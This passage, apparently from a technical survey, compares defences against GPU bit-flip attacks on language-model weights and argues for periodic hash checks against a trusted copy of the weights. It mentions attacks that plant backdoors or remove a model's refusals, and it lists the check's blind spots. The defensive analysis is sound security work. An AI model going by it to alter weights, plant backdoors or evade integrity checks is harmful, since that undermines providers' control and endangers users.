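| BitFlipScope | restores about 80% of the lost accuracy without a clean copy | several dozen to a few hundred test runs | not tested |

The defences with the best results against informed attackers protect only against attacks meant to ruin a model, and those tested against attacks on its refusals mostly failed. Because a provider cannot know which goal an attacker will choose, defences that work regardless of the goal are preferable.

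### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

Every bit-flip attack has to change at least one stored bit, whether it aims to ruin the model, plant a backdoor, remove refusal or prolong answers. Regularly comparing all the weights in GPU memory with a trusted copy therefore detects the attack without assuming anything about how the damaged model behaves. An attacker who knows about this check gains little, because the attack still has to change the weights.

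Karamat and colleagues object that such comparisons are often impractical for large models, because moving the data from storage or over a network takes too long. They add that stored copies may be split into pieces or be corrupt themselves. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it from main memory to the GPU takes about 6 seconds at 25 gigabytes per second, and copying it over a 10-gigabit network takes almost two minutes.

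Hashes avoid most of this data transfer. The provider divides the clean weights into one-megabyte pieces and stores a 32-byte hash of each, or about 4.5 megabytes in total. The GPU hashes its copy, so only the hashes have to be transferred for the check. If one does not match, the server fetches the clean version of that piece. To repair 25 flips in 25 different pieces, it would fetch only 25 megabytes.

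The remaining overhead is the time the GPU takes to read and hash the weights. *Rotated Robustness* reports that computing RADAR checksums for 6.5 gigabytes of weights on an H200 added about 44 milliseconds, or 148 gigabytes per second. At that rate, checking 140 gigabytes would take roughly one second on a single GPU, or half a second if two GPUs each checked half of the model. A cryptographic hash may take longer, though a GPU can hash many pieces at once. A one-second check every ten minutes uses less than 0.2% of the server's time, but running it for every token, as in the RADAR test, would be far too slow.

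The interval between checks determines how long users are exposed to a damaged model, which would be five minutes on average with checks every ten minutes. Running a quick test such as LM-Fix with every answer could shorten this exposure for most attacks, and the full comparison would detect the rest.

The provider has to compute the hashes from an untampered copy of the weights, in exactly the format the GPU uses after any quantisation. The comparison cannot detect faults that affect a calculation without changing the stored weights, such as those caused by *FATCAT*'s pulses during inference. It also cannot be trusted if the attacker controls the host computer, as in *GPUBreach*, because that attacker can interfere with the check. If the attacker still shares the GPU after the weights are repaired, the same cells can flip again, so after a mismatch the provider should also move the model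 to other hardware and find out who was using the card.
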